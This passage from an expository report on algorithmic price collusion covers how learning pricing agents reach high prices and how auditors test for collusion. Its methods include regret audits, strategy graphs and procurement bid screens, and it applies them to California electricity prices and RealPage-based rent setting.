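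Independent random experiments gradually remove such accidental patterns. Wu and Zeevi prove that prices converge to the Nash level if the experiments stay large enough. If their total size grows more slowly than the number of rounds, early accidents can have a lasting effect. In three simulated runs of 10,000 rounds with the same settings, one pair of sellers ended near the competitive price, one near the collusive price and one in between. All three runs used a schedule of experiments that suits a monopolist, so a seller could cause the problem by following standard advice.

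Wu and Zeevi prove that a seller whose model includes rivals' prices earns more than one whose model leaves them out, although some earlier studies suggested that sellers might gain by ignoring their rivals. When sellers choose between the two kinds of model, the only strict equilibrium is for all of them to include their rivals' prices, and prices then converge to the Nash level. High prices that result from ignoring rivals should therefore not last among sellers that compare their options, but they could last longer among small merchants that install a pricing tool and never review it. Wu and Zeevi also point out that complicated software would make it easy for a seller to deny that it chose to ignore its rivals.

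### Committing to a pricing rule

Pricing software also commits a seller to a rule until someone changes it. Brown and MacKay studied algorithms that set a price in response to a rival's latest price. Such a rule can raise prices even if its response is always the most profitable one.

In the market above, the most profitable reply to a rival's price of p is 1.25 + 0.2p. If seller 2's software applies this rule immediately, seller 1 knows that seller 2 will match a fifth of any price increase. Seller 1's best price is then 1.63, and seller 2 responds with 1.58. Both prices are above the Nash price of 1.56, and both sellers earn slightly more than they would at that price. Seller 2 would choose the same response in a single round, so it is not punishing seller 1.

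If seller 2's software instead matched seller 1's price exactly, seller 1 would charge 2.08. Matching makes undercutting unprofitable, so this version fits the definition of collusion.

Douglas and colleagues report that Brown and MacKay recommend prohibiting algorithms that respond to competitors' prices. Such a ban would stop both of these rules, but not the high prices that bandit algorithms reach without observing their rivals. It would also not stop the strategy that *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes.

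In the main market, two sellers with no production costs offer the same product, and a buyer who will pay up to 1 buys from the cheaper seller. The static Nash price is close to zero. Seller 1 uses an algorithm with vanishing external regret. Seller 2 draws its price at random from the same distribution every round, whatever seller 1 does.

Suppose seller 2 is equally likely to charge any price between 0 and 1. If seller 1 charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, so it learns to charge 0.50 and earns 0.25. Seller 2 makes the sale when it charges less than 0.50, and earns 0.125 on average. The buyer pays 0.375 on average, far above the competitive price, even though seller 2 sets its prices at random.

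Seller 2 can do better by making higher prices more likely. Suppose the probability that it charges at least p is c/p for every price from c up to 1, much like the random prices in the market with one captive buyer. Seller 1 then earns about c at any price in that range. With a slight adjustment, seller 2 can get it to settle just below 1. Seller 2 charges 1 with probability c and loses the sale, but it wins whenever it charges less. Its average profit is

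c × ln(1/c),

which is highest when c is 1/e, or about 0.37. Each seller then earns about 0.37, and the buyer pays about 0.74 on average.

This calculation treats price as continuous. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found essentially the same values numerically for markets with up to 200 possible prices. Their theorem is weaker but more general. If one seller uses any algorithm with vanishing external regret, and the other earns at least as much as it would from uniformly random prices, then the average price stays above some fixed fraction of the monopoly price and both sellers share the gains.

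### Is an equilibrium between algorithms competitive?

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if seller 1's algorithm in that market also has vanishing calibrated regret, the two algorithms form an approximate Nash equilibrium, so neither seller could gain much by switching to another algorithm. Neither seller uses an explicit threat. The researchers conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to expand to cover cases like this.

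Hartline and colleagues reply that an audit of calibrated regret would catch seller 2. Seller 1 charges just under 1 in almost every round, so seller 2 could have earned nearly 1 per round instead of 0.37 by charging slightly less than seller 1. Seller 2's calibrated regret is therefore about 0.63.

But seller 2's regret calculation assumes that seller 1 would not have responded. If seller 2 really charged slightly less every round, seller 1's algorithm would learn to undercut it and prices would fall. Seller 2 is giving up sales now because it expects its rival to adapt, much as a colluding seller does. Seller 2 acts alone, though, and seller 1's algorithm would respond the same way whatever had caused the lower prices. Harrington defines competitive prices as those that would prevail without coordination. By that definition, an average price of 0.74 could arguably be competitive, but under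 the static Nash benchmark, the competitive price would still be near zero.

An auditor could try to avoid this problem by treating any equilibrium in the choice of algorithms as competitive, but the result would depend on which algorithms the sellers could choose. Wu and Zeevi's sellers, who choose between two demand models, end up at the competitive price. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) instead lets firms choose how much their Q-learning agents explore and proves that every Nash equilibrium is collusive, although the firms explore too much to collude fully. When sellers can choose any algorithm, they can commit to retaliate, so the folk theorems apply here too. The static Nash price is a more useful benchmark because it does not depend on which algorithms are available.

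### Coordination that lowers prices

Sellers on large retail platforms also bid for advertising, which adds to their costs. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) simulated two sellers whose Q-learning agents chose both a price and a bid for a sponsored position at the top of the search results.

The result depends on search costs, the effort it takes buyers to look further down the page. When search costs are high, many buyers consider only the top result. Competing sellers then bid heavily for that position and raise their prices to cover some of the cost. The agents learned to bid less, which lowered their costs, and their prices fell below the competitive level. When search costs are low, agents have less advertising cost to save, and the usual incentive to raise prices can outweigh the savings.

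The standard test market shows the rough size of the effect, assuming advertising adds to the cost of each sale. Suppose competition for the sponsored position raises that cost from 1.00 to 1.20. With μ at 0.25, the static Nash price rises from 1.47 to 1.65. If the agents then learn to bid almost nothing and charge 1.60, buyers pay less than they would under competition, but each seller's profit per potential buyer rises from 0.20 to 0.27. An auditor who used the full competitive benchmark of 1.65 would clear the sellers, while one who took their low advertising costs as given would use a benchmark of 1.47 and flag them.

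Zhao and Berman also examined more than 2,000 search keywords on Amazon. Where search costs were higher, greater use of algorithms was associated with lower prices, as their simulations predict. The evidence is indirect, because they had to infer the use of algorithms from how sellers' prices moved together.

A price comparison would miss the coordination on bids, but that coordination would do buyers little harm. The platform loses advertising revenue, though commissions on extra sales can make up for it. Raising its commission rate would help the platform, but raising the minimum bid would not help much, since it pushes the agents towards even lower bids.

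### Inflated costs and other misses

To pass for competitive at a price of 1.80 in the standard test market, colluding sellers would have to exaggerate their costs by 38%, which an auditor might well doubt. But a smaller exaggeration would also raise their profits. If they convinced the auditor that their cost was 1.10, the benchmark would rise from 1.47 to 1.56. They could then charge 1.56 with no risk of being flagged and collect 31% of the extra profit from full collusion.

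The two data-feed sellers that take turns would find it harder to make false claims about their costs. Seller 2 would have to claim a cost of at least 9 to explain its idle weeks, even though it sells the same feed for 9 in the other weeks.

Sellers can also coordinate in ways that show up only in how their prices relate to each other, with nothing unusual in any one seller's prices.

The table classifies each error on the basis that collusion requires strategies that make undercutting unprofitable.

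| Mechanism | Direction of error | Is there a punishment for undercutting? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning agents with memory that stop experimenting | False alarm if the strategies must deter every profitable plan | Usually for a one-round cut, but not for the best alternative plan |
| Coupling between agents without memory | False alarm | No |
| Identical or similar bandit algorithms | False alarm | No |
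| Demand models that leave out rivals | False alarm, though prices can also end below the benchmark | No |
| Software that always makes the best single-round response | False alarm, usually small | No |
| Fixed random prices against a learning algorithm | Disputed | No explicit threat, but the learner would adapt to lasting price cuts |
| Coordination on low advertising bids | Miss | Prices alone do not show it |
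| Colluding sellers that exaggerate their costs | Miss | Yes |

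## Which tests need no competitive price?

To compute a competitive price, an auditor has to estimate what the products are worth to buyers and what they cost to supply. Several other tests don't need the estimate of value, and a few don't need the cost estimate either. The most developed is an audit that Hartline and colleagues proposed in 2024, which checks whether a seller could have earned more by charging other prices, given what its rivals actually did. A competitive seller should miss little of this extra profit, so one that repeatedly forgoes it may be setting its prices to benefit its rivals.

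### Estimating sales at prices the seller did not post

The audit measures the missed profit by calibrated regret. To calculate it, the auditor has to know how much the seller would have sold at other prices in the same round, which nobody observed. Hartline and colleagues get around this by using the randomness in the agent's own choices. In every round, the seller logs

- the probability with which the agent would post each price
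- the price it then drew
- the amount it sold at that price.

The auditor doesn't need the source code, the rivals' prices or a statistical model of demand. The seller can use cryptography to prove that it drew its prices from the logged probabilities.

The auditor divides sales at the posted price by the probability that the agent would post it, and enters zero for every other price. If the agent posts a price one time in five, the auditor multiplies its sales by five whenever it appears. Over many rounds, the entries for each price average out to the right level of sales.

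Hartline and colleagues illustrate the audit with two sellers whose costs are 0.10 and 0.20. Each buyer's values for the two products are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The buyer chooses the product whose value exceeds its price by more, or buys nothing if neither is worth its price. The static Nash prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. The sellers would earn more in total by colluding at about 0.60 and 0.66.

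Suppose seller 2 keeps its price at 0.66, while seller 1's agent posts 0.60 with 80% probability and 0.50 with 20% probability. The log below is invented, but its sales are close to what this market would produce with many buyers in each round.

| Round | Price posted | Share of buyers who bought | Entry for 0.50 | Entry for 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.4250 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.4375 |
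| 3 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 2.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.4125 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.4375 |
| Average | | | 0.44 | 0.3425 |

If seller 1's cost is 0.10, it earns 0.40 × 0.44 = 0.1760 when it charges 0.50, and 0.50 × 0.3425 = 0.1713 when it charges 0.60. Replacing 0.60 with 0.50 would earn it about 0.0048 more each time. It charges 0.60 in 80% of rounds, so its calibrated regret is about 0.0038 per round. Replacing 0.50 with 0.60 would lose money, so it adds nothing to the regret.

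### Giving the seller the benefit of the doubt on cost

The auditor usually knows only a range for the seller's cost. It calculates the regret for each cost in that range and keeps the lowest figure. In the example, replacing 0.60 with 0.50 gains

0.0145 − 0.0975c

when the cost is c. If the auditor can establish that the cost is at most 0.12, the lowest regret is 0.0022. But if the cost could be 0.15, the regret all but disappears, because a seller with that cost would earn about the same at either price.

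The auditor then adds a margin for error and compares the total with a limit. If r is the level of regret the auditor is willing to accept, the seller passes when its estimated regret plus the margin is no more than 2r. With k possible prices, a highest price of h, a probability of at least π for every price, and T rounds, the margin is

k × h × (1/π + 1) × √(2 ln(2k²/α) / T)

where α is the chance of error. A seller whose true regret is at most r will pass with probability 1 − α, and one whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost will fail with the same probability, once

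T ≥ 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kh/r)² × (1/π + 1)².

The example has two prices. The higher is 0.60, and the lower has a probability of 20%. For a regret of 0.0038 to fail, r can be at most 0.0019. With a 5% chance of error, the guarantee then requires about 146 million rounds, or 277 years at one price a minute. Because the margin is part of the pass rule, even a perfectly competitive seller would fail for the first 36 million rounds.

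The margin is this wide because it allows for the largest possible error in every round. An ordinary significance test would need far less data. By a rough calculation, it could distinguish a regret of 0.0038 from zero in about 220,000 rounds, or five months, if each round brought one buyer and market conditions stayed the same. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend their method for online markets with very frequent sales.

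A seller whose software does not experiment enough can add occasional random prices. More experiments make the log easier to audit but reduce profit. When the highest price is 1, giving each of 19 prices a probability of at least 0.1% could raise regret by up to 0.019, several times the regret in the example.

### Sellers that avoid certain prices

Many sellers never post certain prices. A shop that charges 2.99 but never 3.00 would automatically fail the original audit. In 2025, Hartline and colleagues replaced the requirement to try every price with a cautious assumption about the missing ones. Sales do not rise when a price goes up, so the auditor assumes a missing price would have sold as much as the next lower price the agent might have posted. If there is no lower price, the auditor assumes everyone would have bought. Hartline and colleagues call regret calculated this way pessimistic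 calibrated regret, because it is the highest regret consistent with the log.

This adds little for the shop, because the auditor assumes that 3.00 would have sold as well as 2.99, which makes the missed profit one cent per sale. But an agent that has only ever charged 0.60 in the two-seller market fails, because the auditor assumes that all buyers would have bought at 0.50, for a profit of 0.40 instead of 0.17. A seller therefore can't pass just by not testing lower prices.

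Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit can be more lenient than this one and still reliably fail sellers with lasting regret. They also show how to estimate the probabilities from the posted prices alone if the agent changes its behaviour slowly.

The audit tests how the software behaved in one run. A seller who tosses a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive algorithm passes if the coin selects the competitive one. Hartline and colleagues defend this result and prove that no audit of the observable data could avoid it.

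### Why external regret is too weak

Checking for external regret can miss collusion, though it takes less data because it only requires a comparison with each fixed price. The two sellers who charged 3 in most rounds and 21 in the rest had no external regret, and a seller with private information can hide collusion in the same way.

In an example from the 2024 paper, seller 1 can recognize buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as seller 2. This earns seller 1 about 0.178 per round, slightly more than the 0.177 from the best fixed price, so its external regret is below zero. Its calibrated regret is about 0.019, because it could keep charging the first group 0.30 and undercut seller 2 for the others.

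The second price also makes it harder to attribute the collusive prices to a high cost. If seller 1 always charged 0.66, a cost of about 0.38 would explain that price. But a seller with that cost would never charge 0.30. The cost that best fits both prices is about 0.29, and even then the calibrated regret is 0.006.

Hartline and colleagues show that two sellers can both have vanishing external regret at high prices even when neither has private information. In their example, one seller uses a mean-based algorithm such as Follow the Perturbed Leader, and the other can lead it to high prices for a lasting share of the rounds. Both earn more than in any correlated equilibrium. They could not both have vanishing calibrated regret at such prices.

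### Inflated costs and ignored information

Hartline and colleagues concede that colluding sellers can still pass in two ways. One is to act as though their costs were higher than they are. In the two-seller market, if seller 1's cost were about 0.26, a price of 0.60 would be its best reply to seller 2's price of 0.66.

This can happen without anyone lying. In the 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues gave two Q-learning agents the sellers' true costs and no memory of past prices, then ran them 100 times, for a million rounds each time. Most runs ended at prices of 0.60 and 0.65. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10 but only 0.003 at a cost of 0.30. An auditor who used a limit of 0.006 and considered a cost of 0.30 plausible would have cleared Seller 1.

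That comparison leaves out the margin for error. The agents chose among 19 prices and experimented in 1% of rounds, so the margin would have been about 150. No price in the market exceeded 0.95, so no seller could have passed the full rule.

An auditor can narrow the range of costs by investigating the industry. When sellers use third-party software, the auditor could also require the software to log the costs they enter.

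The other gap is information that a seller chooses to ignore. Suppose a seller with no costs knows each morning whether customers will pay up to 14 or only up to 6 that day, and both kinds of day are equally common. It would earn 10 on average by charging 14 on good days and 6 on slow days. If it charges 14 every day, it earns only 7 on average, but its calibrated regret is zero because the best alternative fixed price, 6, would earn only 6. The auditor misses the ignored information because it can judge a seller only against what can be inferred from its prices, and nothing can be inferred from a price that never changes.

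### Mapping how pricing software responds

A log covers only the situations that the agents met. For this reason, *How language model agents reshape price competition*, a 2026 study of price paths between language models, does not call recurring patterns equilibria. Showing that a pattern is an equilibrium would have required testing what happens when one agent departs from it.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose that auditors run such tests themselves. The auditor gets a frozen copy of each seller's software and queries it for its next price after every possible combination of last round's prices. The auditor then draws a strategy graph, with one point for each combination and an arrow to the combination that would follow. If the sellers keep to these policies, every path eventually reaches an attractor, which is either a price pair that repeats forever or a repeating cycle of pairs.

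With three possible prices and two sellers, the graph has nine points. In a simple competitive equilibrium, all nine lead directly to the pair of low prices. In a simple collusive equilibrium, the pair of high prices leads to itself, and every other pair leads first to the pair of low prices and then back to the pair of high prices. Three measurements distinguish the two graphs.

| | Competitive graph | Collusive graph |
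|---|---|---|
| Maximum betweenness: points whose path passes through the busiest point outside the attractor, counting that point | 1 | 8 |
| Attractor in-degree: points that lead directly to the attractor, counting itself | 9 | 2 |
| Average number of steps to the attractor | 0.89 | 1.67 |

Eschenbaum and Meylahn also count the attractors and measure the share of points that belong to the largest connected part of the graph. None of these measurements uses price levels, sellers' costs or demand.

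Eschenbaum and Meylahn chose the measurements by studying all 101 equilibria of the three-price game, then tested them on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning policies with 15 prices and 225 points. The correlation with the collusion index was 0.67 for maximum betweenness, −0.67 for attractor in-degree, and 0.57 for average path length. The other two measurements had correlations between −0.15 and 0.15. Betweenness and in-degree also worked for a second learning algorithm, and when trained agents were paired with agents they had not trained with.

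With a correlation of 0.67, betweenness accounts for about 45% of the variation in the index, so it can help an auditor choose which sellers to investigate but is a poor basis for judging a particular pair. Eschenbaum and Meylahn offer no cutoff and do not treat a high score as a finding of collusion.

The shape of a graph also doesn't show the purpose of the detour. If the high and low prices in the collusive graph were swapped, the graph's measurements would stay the same, but the sellers would settle at the low price. In some of the collusive equilibria, a seller that raises its price sets off the same low prices as one that undercuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found similar behavior in trained agents.

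The method can also miss collusion sustained by the harshest punishment, a grim trigger, under which one price cut leads to competitive prices forever. Because nothing leads back to the high price, the high-price pair becomes a small separate part of the graph, and the method measures only the largest part. Of the 28 equilibria that look competitive by this method, 27 contain a collusive arrangement of this kind, though such arrangements are rare in learned policies.

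Other versions of the audit also use prices. Eschenbaum and Meylahn describe work by Zhou (2026) that classifies attractors by their price and by how many points lead to them. The anonymous *Policy-Graph Audit Method for Algorithmic Collusion Detection in Multi-Agent Pricing Systems* (2026) scores each attractor against the static Nash price and the price that maximizes joint profit. An auditor could use such a score to detect the isolated high price of a grim trigger, but would again need a competitive benchmark.

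The graph's size is a more basic obstacle. With three sellers, 15 possible prices each and a memory of two rounds, the graph would have more than 11 million points. The language models that Fish and colleagues tested saw the last 100 rounds and wrote notes to themselves, so no auditor could list their situations. Agents that choose prices at random or keep learning also lack a single fixed graph.

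### What losing bids reveal

Auctions leave a better record than posted prices because the auditor can also see the losing offers. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) found very few losing bids just above the winning ones in Japanese public procurement, where the lowest bid wins, so many winners could have asked for more and still won.

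Suppose a firm bids 100 and wins 40% of its auctions, and the other bids show that it would still have won 39.5% at 102. If a contract costs the firm c, the higher bid would have raised its average profit by

0.395 × (102 − c) − 0.40 × (100 − c) = 0.29 + 0.005c,

which is positive at any cost. The firm cannot defend itself by claiming high costs, since these would make the low bid even harder to explain. Colluding sellers with posted prices usually have the opposite problem. They would gain by cutting their prices, and a high enough cost can always excuse that.

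A cartel might leave such a gap so that its chosen winner is certain to win. An earlier paper on the same pattern, *Missing Bids* (2019), aims to design tests that competitive bidders would always pass, whatever they know about each other. Chassang and colleagues calculate how many auctions must have been uncompetitive to produce the observed bids. Unlike Hartline and colleagues, who assume a fixed cost, they allow a firm's costs to change from one auction to the next, but they need every firm's bids and the exact auction rules.

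Another test uses repeated bidding. In some Japanese auctions, firms bid again if every first-round bid is above a secret limit. Chassang and Kawai (2025), in *Collusion in Public Procurement*, report that the lowest bidder in the first round was also lowest in the second more than 95% of the time, even when the two lowest first-round bids were almost tied. The second- and third-lowest bidders swapped places about half the time. Differences in cost cannot explain why only the lowest bidder kept its place so consistently.

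Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2019) developed the comparison of narrow winners and narrow losers in *Using Close Bids to Detect Cartels in Procurement Auctions*. Data on school milk contracts in Ohio can be used to check this test, because dairies around Cincinnati are known to have colluded in the 1980s. According to Chassang and Kawai, roughly 80% of narrow winners in the Cincinnati auctions already held the contract, compared with about 20% of narrow losers. Elsewhere in the state, the figures were about 50% and 43%, and the test did not reject competition.

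Cartels can adapt to these tests. Kawai and Nakabayashi found that after an intervention, a group of firms changed how they bid and began to pass a test for bid rigging, but other evidence suggested that they were still colluding and had learned to hide it.

### Testing for approximate equilibrium

Hespanhol and Aswani's test does not require the auditor to supply a competitive price either. But the demand curves the auditor fits to the observed prices imply a competitive price for every round, so the test still has a benchmark, which the auditor estimates from the behaviour under suspicion.

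The simulations also show how much evidence is lost because the test ignores the size of the deviations from equilibrium. With 50 observations, the colluding sellers' average deviation was about 4.5, compared with 0.05 for the competing sellers. To use this ninety-fold difference, the auditor would need to know roughly how large competitors' mistakes usually are.

### Comparing the tests

| Test | What the auditor needs | Main assumption | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
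|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-clearing price | Buyers' values for the full set and for the set without each item, plus costs | Submodular buyers who meet the clearing condition | Sellers at a different static Nash equilibrium | Collusion hidden by an overestimated marginal contribution |
| Regret audit | One seller's log and a range for its cost | A fixed cost and enough experiments | Slow learners, simple pricing rules and short logs | Inflated costs and ignored information |
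| Strategy graph | Frozen copies of all the sellers' software | Fixed policies without randomness and a short memory | Harmless detours in the graph | Grim triggers |
| Procurement tests | All bids and the auction rules, sometimes with each firm's history | Competing firms bid to maximize expected profit | Rare by design | Cartels that disguise their bids |
| Hespanhol and Aswani's test | Prices and outside shocks to demand | Competitors' deviations have a known type of distribution | Competitors whose deviations have another distribution | Colluders whose deviations happen to fit |

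The regret audit can help when the market-clearing price is hard to estimate, as it is when the sellers of the two weekly data feeds take turns at 10 and 9. Seller 1 could have sold its feed for just under 10 in every idle week. If each copy costs the seller c, its calibrated regret is about (10 − c)/2 per week, which is as much as it earns. The auditor only needs to know that copying a data feed costs far less than 10.

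To produce this evidence, seller 1 would have to try a realistic price in some idle weeks, and if it refused, it would fail the refined audit anyway. The formal guarantee is still impractical, because it would take about 149,000 weeks with possible prices of 10 and 11, a probability of at least 10% for each, and r set at 2. In practice, a few successful sales in idle weeks would be strong evidence.

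### A standard of conduct

The regret audit uses a rule about how each seller should behave instead of a competitive price. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* defines competitive behaviour this way, as vanishing calibrated regret. A seller that posts a high price to draw its rivals upward fails the audit, and so does one that posts the same price out of ignorance, because the two look the same in the log. Identical bandit algorithms that settle at a high price by accident would also fail. If the audit is meant to detect collusion, the failures caused by ignorance or accident are false alarms.

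The rule still comes from the one-round game, because regret, like the static Nash price, takes rivals' prices as given. Nisan and Zerah's theorem implies that if all sellers have vanishing calibrated regret at their true costs, their prices will be close to the static Nash price in the standard test market, and at 3 and 2 in the feed market. The audit can therefore enforce the benchmark without anyone calculating it.

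The strategy graph depends on the benchmark less directly. An auditor can measure a graph without knowing any prices, but Eschenbaum and Meylahn selected and tested their measurements using the collusion index, which depends on both the static Nash profit and the monopoly profit.

Tests of conduct and tests of price can also give different results. In the six-item market, where 38 and 100 are both equilibrium prices, the regret audit would clear sellers charging 100, while a comparison with the market-clearing price would flag them.

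The difference matters most when only one seller is keeping its price high. In the standard test market, if one seller stays at 1.80, the other's best reply is 1.61. That is 9% above the static Nash price, so a price comparison could flag both sellers. To avoid being flagged, the cheaper seller would have to drop its price to 1.47, which would reduce its profit per potential buyer from 0.364 to 0.34. Under the regret audit, the cheaper seller passes at 1.61 and only the seller at 1.80 fails.

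## What happened when real markets were compared with a competitive benchmark?

Wholesale electricity is the closest precedent for auditing sellers against a market-clearing price. Megawatt-hours are interchangeable, an auction sets a price for every hour, and years of regulation have left detailed records of what power plants cost to run. So when California's prices rose sharply in 2000, economists could calculate the prices competition would have produced. Researchers who studied apartment rents and petrol prices, where sellers had adopted pricing software, had to use other methods.

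### Electricity prices in California

Suppose three power plants can each supply 1,000 megawatt-hours in the next hour, at running costs of $30, $50 and $90 per megawatt-hour. Demand is 1,800 megawatt-hours whatever the wholesale price, because customers pay fixed tariffs. If every plant runs whenever the price covers its cost, the two cheaper plants meet the demand and the price is $50.

A company that owns both of those plants can raise its profit from $20,000 to $88,000, without help from a rival, by holding back 300 megawatt-hours from the $50 plant. The $90 plant then has to run, and the price rises to $90. Buyers pay $72,000 more, of which $4,000 covers the extra cost of running the expensive plant.

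Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, estimated the competitive price for every hour from June 1998 to October 2000. For each hour, they took these steps:

1. They worked out the running cost of each plant that burned gas, oil or coal, using its fuel efficiency, fuel prices, maintenance costs and, in the Los Angeles area, the price of pollution permits.
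2. They subtracted other supplies from total demand. Nuclear, wind, solar and hydroelectric output stayed at its actual level, while imports fell at lower prices in line with the importers' own bids.
3. They removed plants at random, according to how often each one usually broke down, and found the cost of the last plant needed to meet the remaining demand. They repeated this 100 times and took the average as the competitive price.

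The table compares that price with the actual price in California's main auction for a few of the months.

| Month | Actual price | Competitive price | Share of payments above the competitive level |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1999 | $24.05 | $24.50 | 2% |
| August 1999 | $32.31 | $30.64 | 14% |
| April 2000 | $26.60 | $32.43 | −16% |
| June 2000 | $120.20 | $53.59 | 63% |
| August 2000 | $166.24 | $76.19 | 56% |

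Over the whole period, buyers paid $5.55 billion (standard error $1.19 billion) more than the competitive level, or 33% of their total payments. In the two winters, when demand was low and rain had filled the reservoirs, the gap was about 2% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is good evidence for the method, because a benchmark that left out some large cost would have shown a gap in winter too.

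The competitive price more than doubled between August 1999 and August 2000, as fuel and permits became more expensive and imports fell. That increase accounts for about a third of the rise in the actual price. An auditor who used the previous year's price as the benchmark would have blamed the generators for the entire rise in the actual price.

### A high price without collusion

Borenstein and colleagues measured the gap between actual prices and a Walrasian price, without testing for collusion. The gap therefore includes any price increase that a single company could achieve by holding back output.

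*Pricing and Firm Conduct in California's Deregulated Electricity Market* (Puller, 2007) separated the two explanations by adding two more benchmarks: the price if the five large private generators had acted as a single monopolist, and the Cournot price, which is the price in the static Nash equilibrium when generators choose quantities instead of prices.

Between 5 and 6 p.m., when demand was high, the actual price averaged $16.22 above the competitive price and $52.03 below the joint monopoly price. It differed from the Cournot price by only $3.28, which could easily have been chance. From June to August 2000, the actual price was significantly above the Cournot price but still far below the monopoly price.

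Two generators colluding while the other three competed could have produced the same average price, so Puller examined each company's output separately and found no sign of such a group. An auditor would have flagged these generators under the Walrasian benchmark but mostly cleared them under the static Nash benchmark.

### Was the electricity benchmark too low?

Starting a power plant also costs money, typically between $100 and $7,000 per start, according to *Measuring Welfare in Restructured Electricity Markets* (Mansur, 2007). A plant that spends $7,000 to start and then runs at 100 megawatts for four hours needs an extra $17.50 per megawatt-hour to break even.

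The economists Scott Harvey and William Hogan argued that benchmarks like California's ignore such constraints. It can be cheaper overall to get more power from an expensive plant that is already running than to start one with lower fuel costs. The price may then be above the benchmark, and a cheap plant may stand idle, even though no one is exercising market power.

Borenstein and colleagues calculated that all the plant starts in the period they studied cost about $39 million, less than 1% of the excess payments they had found. *Identifying the Exercise of Market Power* (Joskow and Kahn, 2001) responds to the related argument that generators might leave plants idle because they had misjudged demand. If forecasting were that difficult, generators should also have started plants that then lost money. Joskow and Kahn found one such case among 660 in June 2000. Their work was supported by Southern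 California Edison, a utility that was buying power at the time.

Mansur tested the objection in the market covering Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland. Until April 1999, its rules required generators to bid their regulated costs, so plants ran without market power in the summer of 1998. Mansur estimated how each plant's output responded to prices and costs that summer, then used the estimates to predict its output for 1999. Actual production costs in 1999 were 3 to 8% higher than the predicted output would have cost. The standard method, which ignores start-up constraints, put the excess at 13 to 21%.

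These percentages measure wasted production costs, like the $4,000 in the example with three plants, not the increase in price. In California in the summer of 2000, the estimated waste was about $350 million, compared with $4.45 billion in excess payments. Mansur's correction therefore applies to the smaller part of the California result. A standard price benchmark came within 11 cents of the average 1998 price in Mansur's market ($25.93 against $26.04). This close match is reassuring, but the bidding rules in the summer of 1998 tied prices to the same kind of cost figures that the benchmark used.

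The estimates still depended a good deal on how they were calculated. Joskow and Kahn first estimated the competitive price for August 2000 at $122, then lowered it to $81 after revising their data and methods, partly in response to Harvey and Hogan. They also raised their figure for the market price, so the gap grew from $44 to $99. In every version, prices were well above the benchmark in June and August 2000, but an auditor who had to set a fine would have faced a wide range of figures.

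The Cato Institute's *Mismeasuring Electricity Market Power* objects that if prices never exceeded the running cost of the most expensive plant, that plant could never recover its construction cost, so no one would build it. Cheaper plants do earn margins at the competitive price, and Borenstein and colleagues estimated that these totaled $2.1 billion in the summer of 2000. The problem is worse for data feeds and software, because nearly all of their cost comes before the first sale. For the two weekly feeds that cost nothing to supply, the method used in California would give a benchmark of zero, and an auditor would flag both sellers for charging their static Nash prices of 3 and 2.

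### Testing conduct when costs are unknown

Landlords in the United States increasingly use software that recommends rents, and many buy it from the same company, RealPage. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) asked whether landlords with the same software set rents as if one company owned all their buildings. Public records don't give the cost of renting out one more apartment, so Calder-Wang and Kim could not compute a competitive rent directly. They instead used a conduct test, which compares theories of how sellers behave by the costs each theory implies.

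Suppose an auditor in the standard test market knows the demand formula but not the sellers' costs, and sees two sellers each charging 1.925. If they are competing, each seller's margin should be μ/(1 − q), or 0.39, which implies a cost of 1.53. If they are maximizing joint profit, the margin should be μ/(1 − 2q), or 0.925, which implies a cost of 1.00. Either cost is possible, so the auditor cannot tell from this price alone whether the sellers are competing or maximizing joint profit.

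Now a third seller enters, and all three charge 2.00.

| | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.925 | 2.00 |
| Cost if the sellers are competing | 1.53 | 1.67 |
| Cost if the sellers are maximizing joint profit | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The sellers could have been competing only if their costs rose by 0.14 just as a rival arrived. Joint pricing is the better explanation because it doesn't require this coincidence.

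The new seller is an instrument here, meaning that it changes the margins sellers should charge without affecting their costs. The test depends on costs being unaffected. If the new seller had bid up the price of a scarce input, costs might actually have risen, and the auditor could have mistaken competition for collusion.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimated demand in ten cities from 2009 to 2019, using rents, occupancy and census data on which households rent which kinds of apartment. They built their instruments from how closely each building resembled its rivals in age, quality and number of bedrooms. Under competition, a building with many close substitutes should have a smaller margin. If some of those rivals use the same software as the building and price jointly with it, they should reduce its margin less.

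The test favours whichever of two theories implies costs that are less related to the instruments. A statistic above 1.96 favours joint pricing at the 5% level. For 2009 to 2017, the statistic was 2.93 among users of RealPage's own product and 2.67 among users of LRO, a competing product. There was no significant evidence of joint pricing between the two groups. After RealPage bought LRO in 2017, the statistic for all users together was 1.48, which is inconclusive. Calder-Wang and Kim think this is because the two products continued to run separately.

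This kind of test picks the better of two theories, both of which could be wrong. But it can often do so even when the demand estimates are somewhat inaccurate.

### How much did joint pricing add to rents?

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing added about $25 a month to the rent of each affected apartment in 2019, just under 2% of the average asking rent in their data (about $1,374). They report a total of $1.5 billion a year across 4.2 million apartments, although $25 a month for that many apartments comes to about $1.26 billion.

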